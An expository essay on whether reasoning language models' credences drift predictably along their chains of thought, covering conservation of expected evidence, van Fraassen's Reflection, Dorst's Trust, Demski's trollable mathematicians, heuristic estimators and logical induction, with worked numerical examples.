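# Whether Reasoning Models' Credences Drift Predictably as They Think

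## Credences, chains of thought and the rule against predictable belief change

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought or trace, before it gives its answer. The trace can run to thousands of words as the model tries approaches, checks results and sometimes abandons them, and the probability it would give to a particular claim can change many times along the way. Probability theory restricts these changes. A rational reasoner may expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect its probability for a claim to be higher or lower on average after further thought, because a reasoner that expected this should already have changed its probability. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

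Whether reasoning models obey the rule against predictable belief change matters to anyone who acts on their answers. If a model's probability for the answer it first favoured rises by a predictable amount with each extra page of reasoning, then part of its final probability after a long trace reflects only the trace's length, and a careful user should lower that probability.

### What a reasoning model does

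Users first got better answers to multi-step problems by prompting language models to write out intermediate steps, and developers later trained models to do this, as Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues recount in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek describes such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and gave it a template that asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model produced 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt, and training made those that beat their group's average more likely.

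Half of the score depended on whether the final answer was right, which a program can check by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. The other half depended on whether the output followed the required format. Nobody scored the reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, although nobody had asked for length, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model stopped to recheck earlier steps.

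The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as training on tasks with verifiable outcomes, such as mathematics and instruction following. Used alone, it produced traces that mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore also trained its main model on written examples and with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe this mixture of supervised examples and reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train today's models.

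Verifiable rewards depend only on the final answer, so a trace in which the model's probabilities wander or creep in one direction gets the same reward as an orderly trace that ends on the same answer. This kind of training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to have coherent probabilities partway through its reasoning.

### Credence, confidence and calibration

A credence is the probability that a reasoner gives to a fixed claim being true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats it as a price. A reasoner whose credence in a claim is 60% will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Using the word for a language model doesn't assume that the model has an inner life. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" in a similarly loose way, to mean only what a model's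 output expresses.

Confidence is the probability a model gives to whichever answer it currently favours, and the favoured answer can change. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show a trace in which the answer 12 leads at first and 18 later overtakes it. With invented numbers, the model might give 0.55 to 12 and 0.30 to 18 early on, then 0.20 to 12 and 0.70 to 18 later. Confidence would rise from 0.55 to 0.70, while credence in "the answer is 12" would fall by 0.35, which a graph of confidence alone would not show.

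A reasoner is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. If a calibrated model gives 0.7 to each of 200 claims, about 140 should be true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner whose claims come true 80% of the time when it gives them a 30% probability, which makes it an unreliable guide. He and colleagues warn that language models are often poorly calibrated, whether one reads their confidence from the probabilities of their words or asks them for a number.

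### The rule and where it comes from

Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. H can be true along with E or true without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The same goes for not-E. Substituting gives the law of total probability:

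P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

Suppose the reasoner will check for E, and will adopt P(H | E) as its new credence in H if it finds E and P(H | not-E) if it does not. The left-hand side is then its credence today, and the right-hand side is the average of its possible future credences, each weighted by the probability it now gives to reaching that credence. With more than two possible findings, the sum has more terms but the result is the same.

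Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, has a reference page of the same title that lists two other names for the rule, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's example of a breach comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was guilty, and a good life as proof too, since they believed witches pretend to be good. If both findings raise the accusers' credence in her guilt, their average credence afterward must be higher than their credence before, which violates the rule.

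The rule constrains the average update, though people often state it more strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) and He and colleagues' paper both state informally that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next update, though both test the condition on the average. But the direction can be quite predictable. Someone with a credence of 0.9 may think a check has a 90% chance of raising it to 0.97, provided they think it has a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.27, since 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.9.

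The rule applies to the rechecking common in reasoning traces. Hu and colleagues report a dispute over what rechecking achieves, and one analysis they cite found that reflection at answering time mostly confirms what the model already had and rarely changes the final output. Passing a check should raise a reasoner's credence only slightly if it was nearly sure to pass, and not at all if it was certain to. A model that grew markedly surer after each such check would break the rule.

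A sequence of numbers is a martingale when its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who repeatedly bets one pound on a fair coin. From ten pounds it goes to eleven or nine, which average ten. A rational reasoner's credences in a fixed claim form a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition for a language model as E[θₙ₊ₖ | Fₙ] = θₙ, where θₙ is the model's probabilities over the possible answers after n steps and Fₙ is the prompt and everything the model has produced since. A martingale can move a lot, but its expected change given the information so far is always zero. If part of a credence's movement could be forecast on average from that information, that part is its predictable drift. Because credences stay between 0 and 1, a theorem of Joseph Doob implies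 that a martingale of credences converges to a limit with probability 1.

Calibration and conservation are separate properties, and a model can have one without the other. A model that gives 0.8 to every claim and never changes its credences satisfies conservation, but it is badly calibrated if only half the claims are true. Now suppose another model gives 0.9 to fifty claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to fifty others, of which 5 are true. After long thought, it loses track of its reasoning and gives 0.5 to all hundred. Fifty of the hundred are true, so the model is calibrated before and after, but it violates conservation because anyone who knew its habits could have predicted that every 0.9 would fall to 0.5.

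### A worked example

Suppose a reasoner wants to know whether a whole number near one million is prime. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a natural starting point. Before any divisibility test, the credence that a large number N is prime should be about 1/ln N, which here is 0.072. The reasoner then finds that no prime below 100 divides the number. About 12% of all numbers pass this test, including every prime of this size, so the credence should rise to 0.072 / 0.12, or 0.6.

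The reasoner then does another hurried, error-prone mental test. Suppose the test passes three primes in four and wrongly passes one composite number in eight. The chance of a pass is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives a credence of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 after a pass and 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 after a fail. Since the two results are equally likely, the average credence after the test is 0.6, the same as before it.

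If a reasoner with a credence of 0.6 thought it would end at 0.9 three times in four and at 0.3 otherwise, the average of its later credences would be 0.75. It would have no reason to stay at 0.6, and the difference of 0.15 would be predictable drift.

### Why thinking is a hard case

In the usual setting for the rule, evidence comes from outside the reasoner. For example, a scientist reads an instrument, or a language model working on a biochemical search problem revises its probabilities as observations arrive. A model that writes a trace without search or other tools receives no outside evidence after the question. If the claim is mathematical, its truth already follows from axioms and definitions that the model has.

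Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways of being unsure what a computer running a known program will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the reasoner has not had time to work out. In that case, thinking can and should change the credence, even without new observations. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts.

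Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. A true statement about a digit of π follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. An omniscient reasoner's credence that a given number near one million is prime is 1 or 0 from the start, and the rule against predictable belief change holds only because that credence never changes. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 already violates the axioms from which the rule is derived.

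One way out is to treat the result of the reasoner's own computation as the evidence E, as in the hurried primality test above. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gives a neater case in a comment beneath Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and is 50% sure of it. They then find that setting the height to zero gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula had to pass this check; suppose there was also a 0.1 probability that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway. Credence rises to 0.5 / 0.6, about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring, so the only new evidence is that the formula agrees with it. Before the check, the expected credence was still 50%, because there was a 0.4 chance that the formula would fail and credence in it would drop to zero.

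This solution assumes that the reasoner can put a sensible probability on the outcome of a computation it has not yet done, with less work than doing the computation would take. How far a limited reasoner can do this is a theoretical question, and even logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, does it only in the long run.

### The quantities that studies measure

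*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for conflating the true answer, the answer a model eventually gives, and the probability the model currently spreads over possible answers. Work on drift risks a similar confusion, because studies report three different quantities and the rule has different implications for each. The prime number example can illustrate all three if we assume that the reasoner is calibrated and will answer "prime" or "composite" straight after the hurried test.

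| Quantity | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the number is prime | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in the favoured answer | 0.6 ("prime") | 0.9 ("prime") | 0.7 ("composite") | 0.8 |
| Final-answer forecast | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The rule applies in full to credence in a fixed claim, so a foreseeable net rise or fall in that credence violates it. Confidence in whichever answer the reasoner currently favors can rise predictably without violating the rule. Suppose a reasoner gives "yes" a credence of 0.5, then runs a check that is equally likely to pass or fail. A pass raises its credence in "yes" to 0.7, and a fail raises its credence in "no" to 0.7. Confidence in the favored answer rises by 0.2 either way, but the average credence in "yes" stays at 0.5. This kind of growth in confidence along a trace is one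 of several movements that look like violations but are not.

The final-answer forecast is the probability, at a given point in the trace, that the model's final answer will be correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that an exact forecast of this kind is a martingale as long as the way of continuing stays fixed, whether more thinking improves answers or makes them worse. The forecast already averages over every possible continuation, so its expected next change is zero. The paper calls this forecast the verdict and contrasts it with the commitment, the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now, which can drift. For example, two traces can both have a 50% forecast while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being correct. More thinking will on average hurt the first trace and help the second.

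The rule is a theorem about the exact forecast, so it holds for every model. An estimate of that forecast, such as a model's own stated chance of finishing with the right answer, can violate the rule. A credence can too, because for credences the rule is only a standard of good reasoning.

What a study measures depends on how it takes its readings. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses forced answering, which means cutting a trace at some step, making the model choose immediately among options A to D, and converting its scores for the four letters into probabilities. Tracking each option's probability gives credences in fixed claims, while tracking only the largest gives confidence. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead let the model continue many times from the same point and count the answers it reaches. The share of continuations that end on 18 estimates the chance that the model will give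 that answer. Because this is the chance of a fixed future event under the model's own way of continuing, the estimate obeys the rule automatically, apart from sampling error, however badly the model updates its credence that 18 is right.

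## Theory: should a reasoner with limited computation be able to predict its own changes of mind?

Philosophers have long argued over whether the rule against foreseeable changes in credence applies to people, who forget things and misjudge evidence. Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they change their credences by thinking, and predicting a change may take as much computation as the thinking itself.

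### Reflection and the betting argument

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. Write C₀(A) for a reasoner's credence in a claim A now, and C₁(A) for its credence at some later time. Reflection requires that, for every number r,

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r.

Under Reflection, a reasoner should treat its later self as an expert. If it supposes that it will later give a claim A a credence of 0.9, then under that supposition it should give A a credence of 0.9 now. If it does this for every possible later credence, its present credence equals the average of those credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Reflection therefore implies conservation of expected evidence.

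The argument for Reflection is that anyone who knows the credences of a reasoner that violates it can make a certain profit from that reasoner. The reasoner above had a credence of 0.6 that a number is prime, but expected to end at 0.9 three times in four and at 0.3 otherwise. An opponent buys a ticket from it for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the number is prime. They also make a side bet in which the opponent pays the reasoner 15 cents if its credence rises to 0.9 and collects 45 cents if it falls to 0.3. The reasoner accepts because it thinks a rise is three times as likely as a fall, which makes the bet fair. After the reasoner finishes thinking, the opponent sells the ticket back at the new price. The opponent makes 90 − 60 − 15 = 15 cents after a rise and 30 − 60 + 45 = 15 cents after a fall. This profit equals the predictable drift of 0.15 times the ticket's one-dollar payoff, and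 the opponent can make it without any opinion about whether the number is prime.

Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets like this, each of which the reasoner considers fair but which together guarantee it a loss. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) gives a general version that also covers a fault that leaves the average credence unchanged. Suppose a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 expects to end at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so its average later credence is still 0.5. Suppose it also thinks that if it ends at 0.9, the claim is only 70% likely to be true. The opponent buys a ticket on the claim for 70 cents, with the sale cancelled unless the reasoner's credence reaches 0.9, and makes an even side bet of 10 cents that it will not. If the credence reaches 0.9, the opponent loses the side bet but sells the ticket back for 90 cents, for a net gain of 10 cents. Otherwise,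 the opponent wins 10 cents from the side bet. Briggs's formula for the profit is d(r − n), where d is the probability the reasoner gives to ending at r, and n is its current credence in the claim, supposing it ends there. An experiment that measured only the average change in credence would miss this fault.

### When the later credence is worse

Briggs sorts the published counterexamples to Reflection into six types. One, from William Talbott, involves forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Reflection requires you to lower your credence that you are eating spaghetti to 0.1 now. Another, from David Christensen, involves impairment. You know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms, and Reflection requires you to be 99%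 sure now. Van Fraassen (1995) says most such examples are modeled on Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his judgment. The paper replies to them with a more general account of opinion that does not rely on Dutch books.

The diner would lose money, because an opponent could sell the diner a spaghetti ticket for a dollar during the meal and buy it back for 10 cents later. But lowering the credence during the meal would be absurd, so a certain loss over time can't always show that the earlier credence is wrong. This casts doubt on other arguments of the same form. Some philosophers reject them all, while others look for a principled difference between them, as Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Anna Mahtani asks whether the failure should also make us distrust David Lewis's argument that people ought to update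 by conditioning on their evidence, which means that when they learn E, their new credence in A should be their previous credence in A given E.

Briggs thinks Lewis's argument survives. Someone who plans to update in any other way has plans that do not fit their present credences, which is incoherence. Someone who breaks Reflection may only suspect that they will reason badly later, which Briggs calls self-doubt and considers a lesser fault. Reflection does follow from the probability axioms, with some idealizations, for a reasoner who is certain that it will update by conditioning and that its evidence will be true. For anyone less sure of their future reasoning, Briggs offers a corrected rule:

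C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the reasoner expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will then support. Briggs applies this to an example from Patrick Maher, in which a magician named Persi is about to report how a fair coin fell. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. You will be certain of heads, so D is 0.05.

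A reasoner who foresees a change in her credence should sometimes make it now. In a case adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a breakthrough, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reason. Briggs accepts that if the scientist expects her later doubts to come from sound evidence and sound judgment, she should lower her credence at once. The scientist and the diner both expect their credence to fall, but only the scientist expects the later credence to rest on better grounds. Likewise, when a model's credence drifts predictably along a trace, there is a fault somewhere. To tell whether the early credence was too low or the late one is too high, one needs to know which better matches how often the claims turn out true.

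### Trust, a weaker principle

Reflection also fails for a reasoner that neither forgets nor takes drugs if it is unsure what its evidence supports. In *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst imagines a panel whose members share the same evidence, one of whom, the expert, has the credences that the evidence supports. Only you and a colleague named Imani could be the expert. Imani is certain that she is, and you think it equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, you should adopt 0.5. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and the right credence is 0. Dorst shows that, in general, Reflection holds only for a reasoner that is certain that the rational credences leave no doubt about which credences are rational.

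His replacement, Trust, uses thresholds where Reflection uses exact values. Write P(p) for the credence in p that the evidence supports, whatever that is. In its simple form, Trust requires

P(p | P(p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Under Dorst's Trust principle, if you learn that your evidence supports a credence of at least 0.7 in a claim, you should have a credence of at least 0.7 in it. The same condition applies after any further information. Dorst uses "at least" instead of an exact value because he thinks rational credence should correlate with truth. Learning that the rational credence is high can then never count against a claim, but learning that it is exactly 0.5 can, because this rules out higher values. He also argues that a reasoner always prefers to use free evidence if and only if Trust holds.

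Applied over time, Trust implies that a rational credence now lies between the lowest and highest rational credences the reasoner might have later. A reasoner at 0.6 that is certain to end above 0.8 therefore violates Trust. But a reasoner can satisfy Trust and still drift on average, as an example in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) shows. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will see this and become certain of heads. If it lands tails, she will fail to update and stay at 0.5. Her credence in heads is 0.5 now, but her average later credence is 0.75. She satisfies Trust because a later credence of at least 0.5 is guaranteed, so learning that she will have one gives her no new information, and a later credence of 1 guarantees heads. She violates Reflection because a later credence of exactly 0.5 guarantees tails.

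The agent in the coin case is like a reasoner that looks for a proof, becomes sure of the claim if it finds one, and keeps its old credence if it doesn't. Its credence rises on average because it ignores the evidence from a failed search. Zollman and Dorst's agent can make this mistake while staying consistent at each moment only if she doesn't know her own credence. Otherwise she would notice that it was still 0.5 and infer tails. They find that if she reliably acts on her credences, she will learn them from the prices she posts for bets. Then either she corrects herself or an opponent who can respond to her prices will exploit her, though an opponent who must fix all the bets in advance cannot. So a consistent reasoner can keep making this mistake only if its actions don't reliably reflect its credences, and Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence should mean for such a reasoner.

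### What thinking costs

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) starts from the problem that logical omniscience requires anyone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking instead holds a reasoner to a logical fact only once the reasoner knows it, so until then a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 breaks no rule. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought, without new empirical evidence. He applied the idea to computer chess, where the rules already settle whether a position is winning, but a program can reasonably revise its probability of winning as it examines more moves.

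Neither idea justifies predictable drift. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a remote digit of π is even knows that computing the digit would move their credence to 0 or 1. They consider both outcomes equally likely, so they can't predict which way it will move, and their expected credence is still 0.5. The effort of thinking matters only when a further computation would reveal the direction of the change.

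Suppose a reasoner gives 0.6 to each claim of a certain kind, 75% of these claims are true, and long thought takes its credence to 0.75 on average. It could find this out by reviewing its past reasoning. If its penalty is the squared distance between its credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), its average penalty is 0.21 at a credence of 0.6 and 0.1875 at 0.75, so the correction reduces the penalty by 0.0225 per claim. If the reasoner will meet only one such claim, and the computation needed for the review outweighs that reduction, it does better to keep its credence at 0.6. Over a thousand claims, the same review would reduce the total penalty by 22.5. Once the reasoner has the result, applying it takes a single addition, so limited computation no longer justifies ignoring it.

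The betting argument needs a matching adjustment, because an opponent who has already computed the digit of π can beat anyone who hasn't, even if the loser reasoned well. Zollman and Dorst therefore propose that the opponent should have the same evidence and computational limits as the reasoner, so that it can't solve any class of hard problems the reasoner can't. A loss then counts against the reasoner only if the reasoner could have foreseen it on its own. Logical induction is a formal standard with a similar restriction, since it considers only betting strategies that a program can carry out efficiently.

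### Reasoners that anyone can mislead

Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a limited reasoner can go badly wrong by conditioning on every proof it sees. The result covers any reasoner whose probabilities for statements of arithmetic can be computed by a program, respect elementary logic, and give no theorem a probability of zero. If such a reasoner is uncertain about a statement x, a "troll" who shows it only genuine theorems can drive its credence in x as low or as high as the troll likes, as long as nobody has proved or refuted x.

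The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has three steps.

- There is always a theorem t to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most one half on the supposition that x is true. If there were none, the reasoner's probabilities would yield a program that separates every provable statement from every refutable one, and logicians have proved that no such program exists.
- Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is one too, and the troll can prove it to the reasoner.
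- The proof rules out the possibility that x is true and t false, which made up at least half of the probability of x. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.

The troll then repeats this with another theorem. If each round exactly halves the odds, a credence of 0.5 falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and is below 0.001 after ten rounds. To raise the credence, the troll proves that various refutable statements imply x. Demski compares lowering the credence this way to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, and hearing of it may lower someone's confidence in that axiom.

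The reasoner obeys conservation of expected evidence at every step, judged by its own probabilities. Suppose its credence in x is 0.5 and its credence in t given x is also 0.5. Its credence in "x implies t" is then 0.75. Learning that the implication is true would lower its credence in x to 1/3, and learning that it is false would raise it to 1, since an implication is false only when its first part is true. The expected credence is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its current credence. But the implication is a theorem, so the reasoner will never learn that it is false, and anyone who knows how the troll picks proofs can predict each fall in its credence.

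Demski worries more about reasoners trolling themselves, by choosing misleading proofs to look at next, than about outsiders trolling them. A reasoner that searches only for arguments in favour of its first answer could mislead itself this way without making an invalid inference. The obvious defence is to account for how the evidence was selected, just as someone shown only blue balls from a pit should account for a suspicion that they were picked for their colour. Demski had not found a good way to model this. The follow-up post *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, since a weaker troll can use theorems that cut the odds by less than half.

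Sam Eisenstat found a reasoner that resists trolling, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It assumes that true statements arrive one at a time, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every statement some chance. Any statement that contradicts earlier ones by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is skipped. The reasoner's credence in a statement S is the probability that S will turn up somewhere in the sequence. When it sees a statement proved, it conditions on both the statement and its place in the sequence.

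While S remains open, the credence in S can't fall below μ(S), because S might always come next. It also can't rise above 1 − μ(not-S), because not-S might come next instead. If μ gives S and not-S a 1% chance each, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever the troll does. The credences also converge to values that depend on which statements nature announces but not on their order.

This protection is weak for most statements. A commenter beneath *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that the chances in μ must add up to 1, so only finitely many statements can have a chance above any given threshold. A troll can still push the credence in all the others across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The reasoner also never learns from the troll's behaviour, because it expects the next statement to come from the same fixed distribution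 however many one-sided proofs it has seen. Eisenstat's construction therefore limits how far a troll can push a credence and guarantees that the credence eventually settles, but someone who knows the source of the proofs may still be able to predict its movements before then.

### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The troll's victim expects its credences not to drift, but they do, so a reasoner's own forecasts are a poor test of whether it obeys the rule. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, faced a similar problem when they tried to formalize mathematical guesswork. Their paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), studies a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns its best estimate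 of Y given those arguments, written G(Y | Π).

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, for an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, the exact sum. The initial estimate was 12 too high, but the estimator could not have predicted this from the information it had at the start.

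Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version, which they call iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π. Asked to guess what it would estimate after seeing more arguments, the estimator should give its present estimate. A further condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator see no correlation between its error and any estimate it has made from the same arguments or fewer. If it did see one, it could improve its estimate by adding a multiple of the other.

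Both conditions concern what the estimator predicts about itself, so an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and answering them with its present one. A language model could do the same if someone asked whether it expected to change its mind. The researchers therefore also define accuracy, which they measure from outside the estimator. Given a known distribution of problems, an estimator is accurate with respect to some predictor if its error is uncorrelated with that predictor over the distribution. If the predictor is a constant, the errors must average zero.

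Even this can be computationally infeasible. They prove that, for estimating the expected product of several jointly normal random variables, finding an accurate estimator with a simple linear form is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. They conjecture that no efficient method gives an accurate estimator of any form for this problem. For estimating a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, ordinary linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to three chosen predictors. So an estimator can avoid errors that a few simple quantities would predict, but requiring more may take too much computation.

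### No drift that is cheap to predict

These arguments support a weaker requirement than a ban on all drift. A reasoner should avoid drift in a direction it could have forecast if the later credence is more accurate and the correction would have been worth the computation needed for the forecast. If the later credence is less accurate, the reasoner should keep its earlier credence or discount the later one, as Briggs's corrected rule does.

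The requirement is stricter for changes in credence that take less computation to predict. A steady rise in credence with each page of reasoning clearly violates it if the rise is larger than the evidence justifies, because predicting the rise takes only a page count and one number estimated from earlier traces. If predicting a change would require solving the problem, the model violates no requirement that a limited reasoner could meet. Some changes could be predicted with a moderate amount of computation, for example by a second model trained to read the first one's traces. Whether these count as violations depends on how much computation the first model could reasonably have spent on checking itself.

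## Logical induction: convergence, self-trust and what they promise

Logical induction gives a precise meaning to drift that can be predicted with little computation. Garrabrant and colleagues, who developed it in 2016, require that no betting strategy a program can carry out in a reasonable time can profit without limit from a reasoner's credences. From this requirement they prove that the reasoner's credences converge, and that in the long run its credence in a claim matches the credence it expects to have later.

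### Sentences as shares

A logical inductor gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its credences each day. Pₙ(φ) is its credence in the sentence φ on day n, and also the price in dollars at which anyone can buy or sell a share that pays a dollar if φ is true. A program called the deductive process lists more and more theorems over time. In the standard example, its list on day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

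The bettors are programs called traders. Each day, a trader places orders for finitely many sentences, and the orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can buy gradually more as a price falls, but it can't switch from buying to selling at an exact threshold. Without this condition, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. If the price were below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. At 50 cents or more, it would be false and they would sell. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it does neither.

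On any day, many of the sentences a trader has bet on are still undecided, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

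For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings that are worth at least $10 in every plausible world once the theorem is listed.

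### Why such a reasoner exists

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. The main step is finding prices at which a given trader can't win. They define an operation that takes any set of prices, adds the number of shares of each sentence that the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this operation leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't gain in any world.

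The algorithm then combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It gives each trader several budgets, scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than each budget, and adds up the scaled orders with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total loss bounded. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These gains add up to at most a dollar, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any other trader.

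### Why credences converge

According to the convergence theorem, the credence Pₙ(φ), which is also the price of a share in φ, approaches a limit as n grows for every sentence φ. If it did not, there would be two values, say 0.50 and 0.60, such that the price fell below the lower and rose above the higher infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each fall and sell it at the next rise, for a profit of at least 10 cents per round trip, whether or not φ is true.

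This trader violates the continuity condition, so the proof uses one that trades gradually. It starts buying when the price falls below 0.525 and owns a full share once the price is below 0.50. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.575 and has sold everything once the price is above 0.60. Every purchase is at least 2.5 cents below the midpoint of 0.55 and every sale at least 2.5 cents above it, so each round trip earns at least 5 cents. The trader never holds more than one share. If it bought 10 shares before its first sale, 100 before its second and 1,000 before its third, its possible losses would be unbounded, and its profits wouldn't count as exploitation. With the one-share limit, it never risks more than 55 cents, while its profit grows without limit. This contradicts the criterion, so the credence must converge. Doob's theorem that a martingale of credences converges has a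 similar proof that also counts how often a sequence can cross an interval.

The limits satisfy the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms leave open. But convergence doesn't rule out drift. A credence that climbed predictably from 0.50 to 0.90 and then stayed there would also converge. A trader that foresaw the climb would make 40 cents on each share it bought, but the criterion allows bounded profits. The criterion constrains drift only when the same foreseeable change keeps happening across a sequence of sentences.

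### Buying at 0.50 and selling at 0.60

Suppose that a program can write out the nth sentence of a sequence, φₙ, in time polynomial in n, although proving or refuting φₙ may take far longer. Suppose also that the price of φₙ is always $0.50 on day n and $0.60 on day 2n. A trader that buys one share of every φₙ on day n and sells it on day 2n doesn't exploit the market, because its possible loss grows in proportion to the number of days. By the end of day 1,000, it has sold 500 shares for a profit of $50, but it holds another 500 that cost $250. If the sentences behind those shares all turned out to be false, it would be down $200.

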